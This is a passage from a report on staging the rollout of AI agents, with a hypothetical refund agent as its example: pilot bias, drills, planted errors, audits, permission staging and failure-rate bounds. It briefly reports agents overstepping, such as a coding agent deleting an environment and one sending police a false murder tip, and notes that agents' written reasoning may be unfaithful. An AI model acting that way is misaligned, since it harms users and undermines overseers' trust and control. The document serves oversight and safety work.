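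A dry well is unusually clear evidence, because it helps predict the result of the next one and nobody can argue that it was a success. An agent's failures are often easier to explain away. When Amazon's cloud service failed after its coding agent deleted an environment, the company blamed an engineer's access settings. The refund company could similarly blame a fraudulent payment on a confusing policy or a careless reviewer, and it might be partly right each time.

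### Learning from good results

Success probably commits an organisation more by changing what people believe about risk than by making them attached to their choice. In Staw's experiment, people who had chosen a division that then succeeded gave it only about $9.2 million of the $20 million, so success did not make them especially attached to it.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared two ways of learning about risk in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They gave 100 students pairs of gambles to choose between. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked, with one outcome shown per press, before choosing a gamble to play for real.

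In one pair, students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who had read the probabilities, 36% took it, compared with 72% of those who had learned by pressing the buttons. Only 25 students in each group faced this choice, but the other pairs showed the same tendency. People who learned from experience chose as if rare events mattered less than their probabilities warranted.

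Small samples explain much of this. A typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, seven or eight for each gamble. Someone who sees seven outcomes of the risky gamble has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) examined more than 70,000 choices and found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, though some of it remained even when people had seen representative samples.

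The refund pilot has many more cases than the student has presses, but serious failures are also much rarer than the student's losses. If the agent fails seriously once in 10,000 cases, 3,000 cases will contain 0.3 serious failures on average, compared with 0.7 losses in the student's seven presses. In that sense, the company knows less about its serious failures than the student knows about losses.

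Managers have one advantage over the students, who could not know that a large loss was possible until they saw one. Managers know that fraud exists, and they can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. But they may find two months of watching the agent work well more persuasive than a calculation showing that it could still fail up to 1,000 times a year.

A successful pilot may also make managers less likely to scrutinise the expansion. In a preliminary test, Feldman and Wong found that people were much less inclined to act after positive results than after negative ones. If the company has already scheduled the expansion, satisfied managers can let it go ahead without close examination simply by doing nothing. The experiments did not test this scenario.

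However, managers may be less likely to persist through later failures if the pilot was flawless than if it had frequent problems that engineers fixed. In *A learning-based explanation of escalation of commitment, sunk cost, and entrapment*, Goltz proposes that persistence depends on the pattern of earlier gains and losses. In learning experiments, animals rewarded with food only some of the time generally keep trying for longer after the food stops than animals rewarded every time. By the same reasoning, a serious failure after a flawless pilot would stand out as a change, while managers who had seen problems come and go during a troubled pilot might expect this one to pass too.

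### Near misses that count as successes

A pilot can reveal a serious danger and still make people more confident. Dillon and Tinsley studied this effect in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). A near miss is an event that would have been a disaster without good luck.

In one experiment, people judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made several questionable decisions under time pressure. The decisions were the same in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded in one, succeeded only by luck in another, and failed in a third. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one and well above the one who failed.

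In another experiment, people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might damage it. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, although everyone had the same estimate of the danger. Dillon and Tinsley argue that the near misses made the risk feel smaller without changing people's view of the odds.

People can reasonably become more confident after escaping harm. If engineers are unsure how well a rover withstands storms, each storm it comes through with its wheels intact is some evidence that it withstands them well. But if the wheels nearly came off, the journey is a warning, even though the rover reached its destination.

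NASA's space shuttle is the best-known case. Insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which investigators had pictures, and NASA came to treat the damage largely as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard.

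Suppose reviewers in the refund pilot stop three $20,000 payments to fraudsters. The company could truthfully write in its final report that there were no serious failures and that human oversight worked. But three attempts in 3,000 cases imply about 1,000 in a million. If lighter review stops 80% of them, the company will make about 200 such payments a year and lose about $4 million.

### From a good result to a commitment

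These findings suggest how a successful pilot might commit a company to an agent, but the following sequence is a hypothesis because none of the studies followed an organisation from an agent pilot to wide use.

The commitment begins with ordinary planning. The manager who ran the pilot presents the result to the board and becomes the project's sponsor. The finance department puts the expected savings into next year's budget. The company stops replacing staff who leave because it expects the agent to do their work soon. None of this requires anyone to be biased, but the company makes these commitments when it has the least evidence about rare failures.

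Expansion can also give people outside management a stake in the programme, as it did with Kenya's contract teachers and their union. With an agent, those with a stake might be the vendor, the engineers who maintain it and departments that have come to rely on its output.

Suppose the refund agent handles 83,000 cases in its first month of wide use and has eight serious failures. The two-month pilot had none, but it makes up only 3.5% of the cases the agent has handled. The sponsor may still describe this as one bad month after two good ones, which gives the pilot about two thirds of the weight because it counts months instead of cases.

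The pilot's results are consistent with the new figures. Eight failures in 83,000 cases is about 1 in 10,000, and a pilot of 3,000 cases would probably miss failures that rare. The company therefore doesn't need a special explanation for the bad month, such as inexperienced users or a new policy. But a manager who believes the pilot proved the agent reliable will look for one, and will usually find something plausible because a lot changes during an expansion.

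The budget may make this worse, because once the company has counted on a saving, a smaller one can look like a loss. In the last of the poker experiments, players were more likely to keep investing when the researchers described outcomes as losses instead of gains. Managers who are behind on their savings target might similarly extend the agent to more cases to try to catch up.

By this point, going back to the old process has become expensive. The company no longer has enough experienced staff to handle refunds, and the remaining staff may have forgotten parts of it. The company may also have ended its contract for the software that process used.

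Organisations do sometimes reverse course, as Evidence Action did with No Lean Season and Anthropic did with internet access in its evaluations. Comparing companies whose agents fail equally often could test the hypothesis. If it is right, companies that cut staff earlier should take longer to restrict their agents, and so should companies where the original sponsor still decides whether to restrict them.

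### When continuing is reasonable

A company that carries on after bad news may have good reasons. Suppose staff can handle a refund for $3, including the cost of their mistakes. The agent costs $1 per refund to run and another $2.10 in errors, the true average in the earlier example. Its total cost is $3.10, so a company that knew this would keep its staff on refunds.

The pilot had no serious failures, however, so the company expected each refund to cost $1.10 in total and expanded. It has since learned the true cost. Returning to the old system would save $100,000 a year, but hiring and training new staff would cost $500,000. The change would take five years to pay for itself, and the agent may well improve in that time, so continuing is now sensible even though expanding was a mistake.

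This problem differs from escalation because the company is judging the agent's prospects correctly, and a new manager with no reputation at stake would make the same choice. The pilot had already led the company to give up its staff too readily.

Now suppose serious failures happen once in 4,000 cases. The agent's total cost rises to $6.10 per refund, and returning to human staff would save $3.1 million a year, enough to recover the $500,000 cost of hiring them in about two months. If managers keep the agent because they have already spent $2 million on it, they are escalating, since that money is gone whatever they decide. The hiring cost should count in the decision because the company can still avoid it.

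Real decisions are harder because nobody knows the true failure rate. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) tested a theory that people often continue because the evidence is ambiguous, not because they want to justify themselves, in *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality on Escalation of Commitment*. Waiting for clearer results can be reasonable if the delay costs little, but it is harder to defend when each extra week may bring another $20,000 loss.

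Companies can also give up too soon. In the poker experiments, players who had not made the earlier investments themselves were more likely to abandon rounds that were worth continuing. Someone with no attachment to a project may therefore avoid continuing it for too long but be more prone to ending it too early.

If the refund agent's true rate of serious failure is only 1 in 100,000, there is still a 56% chance of at least one such failure among its first 83,000 cases. At that rate, serious failures cost 20 cents per refund and the agent's total cost is $1.30, less than half that of human staff, so abandoning it after a single failure would be a mistake. Eight failures in the same month would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher if they were independent, because the chance of seeing that many at such a low rate would be about three in a million. If one misread policy caused all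 eight, they might amount to a single fault that the company could fix.

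## Designing rollout stages that expose hidden risks

A stage is one step of a rollout, with a fixed size and fixed conditions, and a gate is the decision at its end to expand, hold or go back. Stages work better when each one includes a condition that would expose a particular hidden risk, while the agent still handles few enough cases for the company to withstand the damage. Companies often plan stages by size alone, such as 1% of the work, then 10%, then all of it.

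If the refund company ran its pilot for ten times as long and all 30,000 cases passed without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. But the company would know nothing about hurried reviewers, reluctant users or an agent that can change bank details, because the extra 27,000 cases would include none of them. It could learn more about these risks from a few hundred cases under those conditions.

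### Testing under ordinary conditions

The economist John List proposed "option C thinking" in *Optimally generate policy-based evidence before scaling* (2024). A conventional A/B test compares people who receive a programme with people who don't, usually in favourable conditions. Option C adds a version the organisation could keep up at scale and tests it alongside the "best case" version, as VoxDev's *Ideas getting bigger and better* explains.

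Al-Ubaydli and List's 2024 article in Issues in Science and Technology describes a preschool that List and his colleagues started in Chicago to test ways of narrowing the achievement gap between children. A programme for thousands of schools could not rely on exceptional teachers, so they recruited the sort of teachers who would normally work in that district. A few were excellent, which let the researchers test the curriculum with both excellent and ordinary teachers.

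The article also describes a smart thermostat that failed to deliver its expected savings because most customers undid its energy-saving settings. The engineers could have found this out before launch by testing the settings customers actually chose.

The refund company could run two versions of its agent at the same time. In the best-case version, volunteers use the agent and the vendor's engineers are on call. In the ordinary version, the company picks staff at random, gives reviewers only the time they will have after expansion, and allows only the vendor help it plans to pay for then. If the agent gets 97% of refunds right in the best-case version and 91% in the ordinary one, the extra help adds six percentage points, and the company can decide whether to keep paying for it. With only the ordinary version, the company could not tell whether the agent was poor or just needed more support.

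*A Practical Guide to Designing Scalable Evaluations*, from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), explains how to choose staff for a pilot. The organisation running the pilot works out how it would recruit at scale, lists every acceptable candidate, and picks from that list at random. IPA recommends choosing sites at random too. If some refuse, it suggests choosing sites that resemble the rest and recording how they differ. For a school programme that could afford to test in only one district, IPA and the education ministry used national data to find zones whose schools were close to the national average.

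Reluctant offices are especially informative for an agent pilot, because they will have to use the agent eventually. A company that lets them opt out should at least record why they refused. Their objections may reveal awkward cases that keener offices don't have.

Testing under ordinary conditions costs more, and some customers will get worse service than they would in a well-supported pilot. Al-Ubaydli and List accept that larger first trials are expensive and worry that funders will give the money mainly to famous researchers. ANU's *Making evidence scalable from the start can prevent policy ‘voltage drops’* recommends the approach especially for ideas with high fixed costs. The argument also applies to agents because, although their software may be cheap to start using, letting experienced staff go is a large commitment.

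The case for option C rests mostly on reasoning and on examples that its supporters chose. List's 2026 paper is theoretical. Al-Ubaydli and List believe that people can easily foresee why an idea would fail at scale if they make themselves ask. This seems optimistic for AI agents, since few people would have predicted that an agent would send the police a false tip about a murder. *Using AI to Generate Option C Scaling Ideas*, by Fatchen, List and Pagnotta, uses AI to suggest what to test, with early education as its example. This could add to the list of possible problems, but it can't guarantee that the list is complete.

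### Varying the agent's share of the work

A small pilot can miss harms that depend on scale, even if it includes ordinary staff and customers. In a small experiment in Seattle, Uber users who received a $5 coupon took more rides, and the extra earnings covered the discount. When Uber offered the coupon to a larger group in the same city, there were too few drivers. Fares and waiting times rose, and overall demand fell.

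Randomised saturation is a way to look for such effects. Researchers assign each area a random share of people to treat, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, then randomly choose whom to treat within each area. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) credits Hudgens and Halloran (2008) with showing that this two-step method can separate a treatment's direct effect from its effect on others nearby.

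In a French trial of job counselling, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012, *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects*) randomly assigned 235 local job markets to have 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible young graduates offered intensive help from a private agency. They suspected that the graduates who got help might simply take jobs from those who didn't. The trial was one of the first to randomise whole labour markets in this way.

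J-PAL's *Job placement and displacement* reports that, after eight months, graduates offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than others in the same area. But those others were 2.1 points less likely to have it than graduates in areas with no counselling. The net gain was only 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In extremely competitive job markets, graduates not offered counselling were 7.7 points worse off if others in their area were offered it than if nobody was. After a year, even the advantage over others in the same area had gone.

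Without the 0% areas, the 2.5 points would have looked like a success. The true effect could also be worse than the full trial's results indicate. In their slides, Crépon and colleagues note that young graduates may compete with other job seekers, whose losses the trial did not measure, and that displacement is hard to detect when it is spread thinly over a large population.

The refund company could use the same method for an agent that claims compensation from couriers for lost parcels. Suppose that each region has its own courier, and that the company assigns regions at random to give agents none, half or all of the claims. The results might look like this:

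| Share of claims given to agents | Recovered per claim by agents | Recovered per claim by staff | Average per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No claims | $30 | $30 |
| 50% | $37 | $27 | $32 |
| 100% | $28 | No claims | $28 |

In the 50% regions, agents recover $10 more per claim than staff. But staff there recover $3 less than staff in the 0% regions, because the agents' claims have made the couriers stricter with everyone. The 100% regions have no staff claims, so the company compares the agents' $28 with the $30 that staff recover in the 0% regions. Giving agents every claim loses $2 per claim, while giving them half gains $2 per claim on average. A company that looked only at the 50% regions would see a $10 advantage and expand too far.

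The method assumes that spillovers stay inside each region. Lu, Shi and Ding point out in *Estimating within-cluster and between-cluster spillover effects in randomized saturation designs* that markets and movement can carry them further, and give a large cash transfer experiment in rural Kenya as an example. If one national courier served every region, its stricter rules would also hurt staff in the 0% regions, and the comparison would miss part of the harm.

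This design also needs many regions. If average recoveries normally vary between regions with a standard deviation of $4, two groups of five regions will typically differ by about $2.50 through luck alone, so a $3 spillover would be weak evidence. Comparing each region with its own earlier results would help, as would grouping similar regions. The French trial sorted job centres into 47 sets of five similar ones and gave each centre in a set a different share. Baird and colleagues show that varying the share also makes the estimate of the treatment's average effect less precise.

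### Rehearsing a surge of requests

In a surge drill, a company makes many agents ask for help at once, at a time when it can cope with the consequences. A company can run this drill even in a small rollout, because the pressure on reviewers depends on the number of requests per reviewer. The refund company could send copies of 120 old requests to its two reviewers at noon. At five minutes per request, the reviewers would need five hours to clear the queue.

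The company can calculate that wait without a drill, but only by assuming that reviewers keep spending five minutes on each request. The drill shows whether they start approving after one minute instead. It also shows whether a manager notices the queue, whether anyone else can help, and whether customers who phone can still reach a person. During the San Francisco blackout, the surge of requests from Waymo's cars also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency services. A drill should therefore test the backup and the main system under heavy load at the same time.

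The company should also watch what the agents do while they wait. IMDA recommends that systems deny an agent's action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. That works for a refund, which only arrives later, but less well for a car blocking a fire engine, because the car stays in the way. Even a waiting refund agent might lock a customer's record or leave an order half cancelled, and a drill can uncover such problems before thousands of agents wait at once.

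A similar exercise can test for correlated failures. The company could run 1,000 copies of its agent in a replica of the payment system and give them all the same ambiguous policy notice. It would measure how many copies misread the notice and how long staff took to spot the errors and stop every copy. No real money would move, so the main costs would be computing and building the replica.

The reviewers' drill would take about ten hours of their time and delay genuine requests that arrived that afternoon. Reviewers may work harder if they know it is a drill, so after announcing the first one, the company could tell them that more will happen without saying when. A small drill can't show whether the software behind the queue can handle many more requests, but engineers can test that separately with artificial traffic. Neither exercise covers a trigger that nobody has thought of.

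### Planting errors for reviewers to find

IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. Few rejections and fast responses may mean that reviewers are approving everything without looking, or that the agent is good and its decisions are easy to check. A company can tell the difference by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch.

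After expansion, the refund company's reviewers handle about 770 cases a week. If the company plants wrong payments equal to about 1% of that number, it will plant around 60 in eight weeks. If the reviewers catch 42 of them, or 70%, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 80% with so few planted errors.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors got through. If reviewers caught 35 real errors in the same eight weeks, and those were 70% of the total, there were about 50 errors and about 15 reached customers.

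This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Planting an obvious error, such as a $5,000 refund for a $50 kettle, would make the reviewers look better than they are. The company can make planted errors more realistic by adapting mistakes the agent made during the pilot, but it can't adapt any kind of mistake that the reviewers have always missed.

Planting errors also raises the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. If 1% of the agent's real drafts are wrong, the planted ones roughly double the frequency of errors. Reviewers will catch a larger share of the real errors while the planting continues, but a company that measures a 70% catch rate and then stops planting should expect the rate to fall.

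The payment system must block a planted refund even if a reviewer approves it. The company should also count how many correct payments its reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The test adds only about 40 minutes of review a week, plus the work of inventing realistic mistakes.

### Auditing cases that nobody reviewed

Planted errors test only the cases that reach a reviewer, but the refund agent decides 96% of cases by itself. To find the errors in those, the company has to audit a random sample afterwards. If auditors look only at complaints or cases where the agent reported low confidence, they will miss mistaken refunds to people who had no reason to complain and mistakes the agent made confidently.

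Auditors should check the order, the receipt and the bank record rather than rely on the agent's explanation of a payment, however plausible. IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. The company should also recheck some cases a few months later, since fraud can take that long to surface.

The two reviewers have 16 spare hours a week. At the 13 minutes per case available in the pilot, they could audit about 74 of the week's 19,000 cases, or around 3,800 a year. If they found no serious failures in a year of audits, the upper bound on the serious failure rate would still be about 1 in 1,300 cases, or nearly 800 failures a year. Audits of this size give a good estimate of the routine error rate but leave a lot of uncertainty about the rate of serious errors.

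The company can improve on this by auditing risky cases more often. Suppose 2% of refunds are large enough to cause a serious loss. If reviewers spend half of their audits on those, they will check about one large refund in ten and one small refund in 500. If they find no serious failures among the large refunds they audit in a year, there were probably no more than about 30 among all large refunds that year. To estimate the total number of errors, the company counts each error found in a large refund as ten and each error found in a small refund as 500.

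The drawback is that the company knows less about small refunds, where a different serious failure could occur, such as sending a customer's bank details to a stranger. It therefore needs to keep auditing some cases of every kind, including kinds that seem harmless.

### Adding one permission at a time

A company can learn how an agent would use a new permission by first having it propose actions that a person then carries out. This is close to the highest of IMDA's four levels of human involvement, "agent proposes, human operates", in which a person reviews and approves every action. In interim guidance issued in August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose any technical controls, according to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026).

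Before the refund agent is allowed to change customers' bank details, it could spend four weeks drafting changes for staff to make. The company would record how often staff disagreed with a draft, and how often the agent proposed a change that no customer had asked for. For the next four weeks, the agent could make changes after a person approved each one. It could then act alone, at first only for customers owed small refunds. The company would change nothing else during the rollout, so if failures increased, it would know to examine the agent's new permissions.

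Some risks stay hidden while the agent only proposes actions. Staff may correct a mistyped account number without recording the correction, which makes the agent look more accurate than it is. The agent also never has to deal with a system timeout that leaves its own change half-finished. Because each draft is short, companies learn little in this period about errors that build up over many steps. They can treat longer tasks as a new permission and start by giving the agent a few full-length complaints.

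Testers should also check that the agent cannot do what the company has not yet allowed. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company. Knovel logged in to accounts with access to only some of the company's data and asked increasingly indirect questions about the rest, such as one hotel's quarterly revenue. It then compared the answers with those given to people entitled to the information. Knovel also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own instructions to see whether it would supply the missing parts.

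If permissions expire, a temporary arrangement can't become permanent by accident. In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, approval to edit files lasts only one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. A refund company could similarly let each new permission expire after three months unless a manager renewed it.

The main drawback of adding permissions one at a time is the delay, since six permissions at eight weeks each would take almost a year. A company could save some of that time by adding harmless permissions together, such as reading stock levels and delivery times, but it should still check each addition against what the agent can already do. It may also have to repeat some of the work, since IMDA lists model updates and tool changes among the events that should trigger a new review.

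### Releasing to a small share first

Software teams often release a new version to a small share of users, compare its error rate with the old version's, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. This is sometimes called a canary release. A company can roll out an agent the same way, which improves on a typical pilot if the company picks cases at random instead of asking for volunteers.

A small first stage works very well for finding faults that appear immediately. If the refund company gives the agent 1% of its cases, the agent will handle about 190 in the first week. A fault that crashes 2% of cases has a 98% chance of appearing at least once among them, and engineers can switch the agent off the same day.

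Slow harms are different because the rollout can finish before they come to light. Suppose the company doubles the agent's share of cases every week, so that the agent handles all cases from the eighth week, and that a fraudulent refund takes eight weeks to discover. By the end of the eighth week, the agent will have handled about 43,000 cases, but evidence of fraud will only just be starting to arrive from the first 190. The error figures may have looked excellent at every step, but the company will have expanded fully before it could see any fraud.

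The organisation could wait at least eight weeks after each increase. It could also keep giving a random 5% of cases to staff for a year, and compare complaints, corrections and lost customers with those from the agent's cases. In the earlier example, staff cost $3 per refund and the agent costs $1 to run, so this would add at most $100,000 a year. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do a job by hand once agents take it over, and handling these cases would also keep some of them in practice.

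A 1% release still lacks most of the conditions that arise at scale. A company that relies only on small releases won't discover the risks those conditions create until the later, larger stages, when they do more damage.

### Matching each risk to a stage

| Hidden risk | Condition that reveals it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot depended on expert help | Ordinary staff and sites, with no extra vendor support | Difference in errors between the ordinary and best-case versions |
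| The agent harms cases or people outside the trial | Regions with 0%, 50% and 100% of work given to agents | Results of staff cases at 0% and 50%, and of all cases at 0% and 100% |
| Reviewers cannot keep up | A surge drill that also loads the backup | Longest wait, and time spent on each request |
| Many agents make the same mistake | One confusing notice sent to every copy in a replica system | Share of copies that misread it, and time taken to stop them |
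| Reviewers miss rare errors | Planted errors, kept infrequent | Share caught, and correct payments rejected |
| Failures go unnoticed | Random audits of unreviewed cases | Errors found in each kind of case |
| The agent misuses new access | One new permission, first as proposals only | Drafts that staff reject, and actions nobody requested |
| Errors build up in long tasks | A small number of full-length tasks | Tasks completed, and how the agent recovered from obstacles |
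| The agent crashes or clashes with other software | A random 1% of cases | Crashes and failed payments |
| Harm appears slowly | A random 5% of cases left with staff | Complaints and corrections after several months |

Testing risks separately makes causes easier to identify, but can miss problems that arise when the risks combine. Reviewers who catch 70% of planted errors on a normal day might catch 40% during a surge, and ordinary staff might do worse than the volunteers did in either case. After testing each condition separately, the company should combine those it expects to occur together. A final drill could use ordinary staff, the agent's full permissions, a surge of requests and some planted errors on the same afternoon.

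The company can plant errors and run surge drills during the pilot because both need very few cases. Varying the share of work between regions needs a much larger rollout, so it should come later.

### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance strongly supports gradual deployment, though mainly as a way to limit damage. On 1 May, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced guidance it had co-written with the Australian Signals Directorate. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the guidance recommends incremental deployment over a large launch. According to the trade publication TechInformed, it advises organisations to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before they expand an agent's autonomy. It also advises considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value, which may be less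 risky than using an agent.

Starting with low-risk tasks is sensible, but success at them is weak evidence of how an agent will perform on other tasks. An agent that resets passwords perfectly for six months has not shown how it handles disputed refunds. The company still needs a stage in which the agent attempts the harder work under tight limits.

IMDA's framework suggests controlling a rollout by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach, for example by starting with trained or experienced users. Option C would do almost the opposite by including ordinary users from the beginning. Trained users probably cause fewer accidents, but a trial with only trained users can't show what untrained ones will do.

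A company can get much of the safety of starting with trained users, and much of the evidence it would get from ordinary users, by limiting what the agent can do instead of who can use it. For example, if the agent can pay no more than $50 without approval, the company can include careless users early. Where even a small mistake would be dangerous, starting with trained users is safer, as long as the company does not treat their results as evidence about everyone else.

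The framework's most detailed example of a phased rollout comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. In October 2025, GovTech gave its own developers two coding agents. It restricted the agents to less critical systems and did not let them connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to other software. During this first phase, GovTech built central logging and had testers attack its safeguards.

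The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published its account. GovTech planned to add developers at other agencies, followed by outside contractors. It would open approved MCP connections to its own developers first, starting with the design tool Figma. People who already knew the agents would therefore try each new connection before anyone else, which would make problems easier to trace.

GovTech's reported lessons from the first phase are mostly about convenience, such as network settings and the burden of constant approvals. It responded to that burden by letting users run agents in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where some commands need no approval. This may well be safe, but approvals became less frequent at around the same time as access widened. The account does not mention planted errors, surge drills or audits of unreviewed work. It shows that a large organisation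 can expand its use of agents in phases, but gives little evidence about whether the phases would have exposed a rare or slow failure.

### Risks that no stage reveals

A company cannot reproduce some conditions by expanding in one region, however it divides the work, because they arise only when many organisations have expanded their use of AI agents. If most retailers replace their refund staff with agents, couriers may rewrite their rules for everyone, and experienced refund staff may leave the occupation. A company that planned to rehire people if its agent failed could then find nobody to hire.

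Attackers can also choose to wait. A criminal who finds a way to fool the refund agent during an early stage, when it can pay only $50 at a time, would do better to keep quiet until the company raises the limit. Skilled testers might find the same trick first, but a series of stages without attacks is no evidence that nobody has found a way to fool the agent.

Other events are too rare for the stages to expose reliably. If the stages cover 200,000 cases in total, a failure that happens once in a million cases has an 82% chance of not appearing during the rollout. At full scale, it would happen about once a year. This matters little if the failure costs $20,000, but a great deal if it costs $20 million.

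For these risks, the company has to limit the damage without knowing how likely it is. One simple way is to cap daily spending, so that the most the company can lose is roughly the cap multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices the problem. If the agent can pay no more than $2,000 a day to recently changed bank accounts, and fraud takes 60 days to detect, the loss by that route cannot exceed $120,000, whatever the failure rate. However, some honest customers who recently changed their accounts will have to wait for payment once the day's cap is reached.

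The cap has to be outside the agent's control, because a limit the agent cannot change is much safer than an instruction to be careful. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, told IMDA that its human resources director sets a cap on the total bank transfer before each run of its monthly payroll agent, and separate secure hardware blocks anything above it. Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology, so its account is not independent.

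Payment caps don't protect against information leaks, which a company can't undo. Terminal 3 guards against leaks by never showing the agent salaries or bank details. The agent works with reference numbers, and the secure hardware does the calculations. A refund company could do the same, but its agent then couldn't notice if five customers suddenly gave the same account number.

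## Deciding whether to expand, pause or go back

At each gate, a company has to decide whether the evidence so far justifies a larger stage, and how much larger. If it decides in advance how it will respond to each possible result, the decision will depend less on how attached its managers have become to the agent.

### How large the next stage can be

After n cases without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A next stage of M cases could therefore bring up to 3M/n serious failures on average. If the company can bear m failures, 3M/n must not exceed m, so:

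M ≤ n × m/3

Suppose the refund company can bear 30 serious failures, which would cost $600,000 at $20,000 each. As long as every stage is free of serious failures, its rollout could grow like this:

| Clean cases so far | 95% upper bound | Largest next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 33,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 330,000, or about 17 weeks of refunds |
| 363,000 | 1 in 121,000 | 3,630,000, or more than three years of refunds |

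This assumes that the next stage differs from the earlier ones only in size. The pilot's 3,000 cases count towards n only if the company ran the pilot with the level of review it plans to keep.

The limit of 30 is also an average. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, a stage of 30,000 cases would have about a one in twenty chance of producing 40 or more failures, though an agent that bad would probably have failed the pilot. At a true rate of 1 in 3,000, the agent has a 37% chance of a clean pilot and would then cause ten failures on average in the next stage. If the next stage goes ahead only after a clean pilot, the expected number of failures in it, calculated before the pilot starts, is 3.7. This is the highest figure for any failure rate.

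An organisation that can bear fewer than three failures cannot make its next stage larger than its existing record. If the refund company could bear only one, a clean pilot would justify a next stage of 1,000 cases. The fifth stage after the pilot would be the first one larger than the pilot.

Such an organisation needs other evidence or a limit on damage. Suppose the company can afford to lose only $40,000, the cost of two serious failures. The rule then allows 2,000 cases. If the payment system sends every refund above $1,000 to a person, each failure costs the company at most $1,000. It can afford 40 such failures, so the next stage can have 40,000 cases.

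Aviation combines flight records with other evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that Airbus A320 aircraft had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000. The paper argues that certification initially needs to justify confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft of the new type are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. The argument also depends on software checks that give some confidence that the software has no faults at all. Nobody can have that confidence in an agent built on a language model, so a company has less evidence to add to the agent's clean record.

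Driverless car companies expand in a similar way. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives this practice a mathematical basis, so that a company can limit the risk at each step while it gathers evidence from safe operation to justify the next. The early stages still expose the public to a risk that nobody has measured well. A company should therefore count harm to customers when it decides how many failures it can bear, even if it would not have to pay for that harm.

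### When a failure occurs

If one serious failure occurs in n cases, the upper bound is the rate at which a result this good, meaning no failures or one, would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For a small p, the solution is about 4.7/n. The company would need 58% more cases to get back to the bound it would have had without the failure. After 33,000 cases, still with m = 30, the figures are:

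| Serious failures | 95% upper bound | Largest next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 11,000 | 330,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 7,000 | 209,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 5,200 | 157,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 4,300 | 128,000 |

The rule would let the company expand even after three failures, because it limits only the damage in the next stage and doesn't test whether the agent is worth using. Three failures in 33,000 cases cost $1.82 per refund. Adding $1 in running costs and 10 cents in routine errors brings the agent's total to $2.92 per refund, compared with $3 for staff.

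### When cases are too alike

Similar cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Suppose the pilot's 3,000 cases came in 300 batches of ten nearly identical requests, and the agent handles each batch entirely well or entirely badly. The company has tested only 300 situations, so the bound is 1 in 100 and the largest next stage falls from 30,000 cases to 3,000. If the cases in a batch are only partly alike, the pilot provides as much evidence as between 300 and 3,000 independent cases.

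A long clean record can become less convincing as it grows. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calculates how confident a cautious assessor should be in a system when the tests may not be independent. At first, the result is close to that of an assessor who assumes independence. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor who assumes independence approaches certainty, while the cautious assessor's confidence rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. This makes sense if a very long run of successes starts to suggest that the same test is being repeated. The companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that confidence does not fall if the system might be perfect, but that exception is of little use for an AI agent.

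The stage-size rule also assumes that each case starts from scratch. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers repeated attempts at a task with several milestones. In its example, the same clean test record is good enough for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. A fraudster could benefit in the same way if the refund agent remembered that it had already accepted a forged receipt. The company can make its clean record more informative by having the agent recheck everything in each new conversation.

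### Checking results as they arrive

Managers will want to check the figures every week, but repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. Suppose the agent causes exactly as many complaints as staff do, and the company compares the two with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If it repeats the test each week for ten weeks, using all the data collected so far, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

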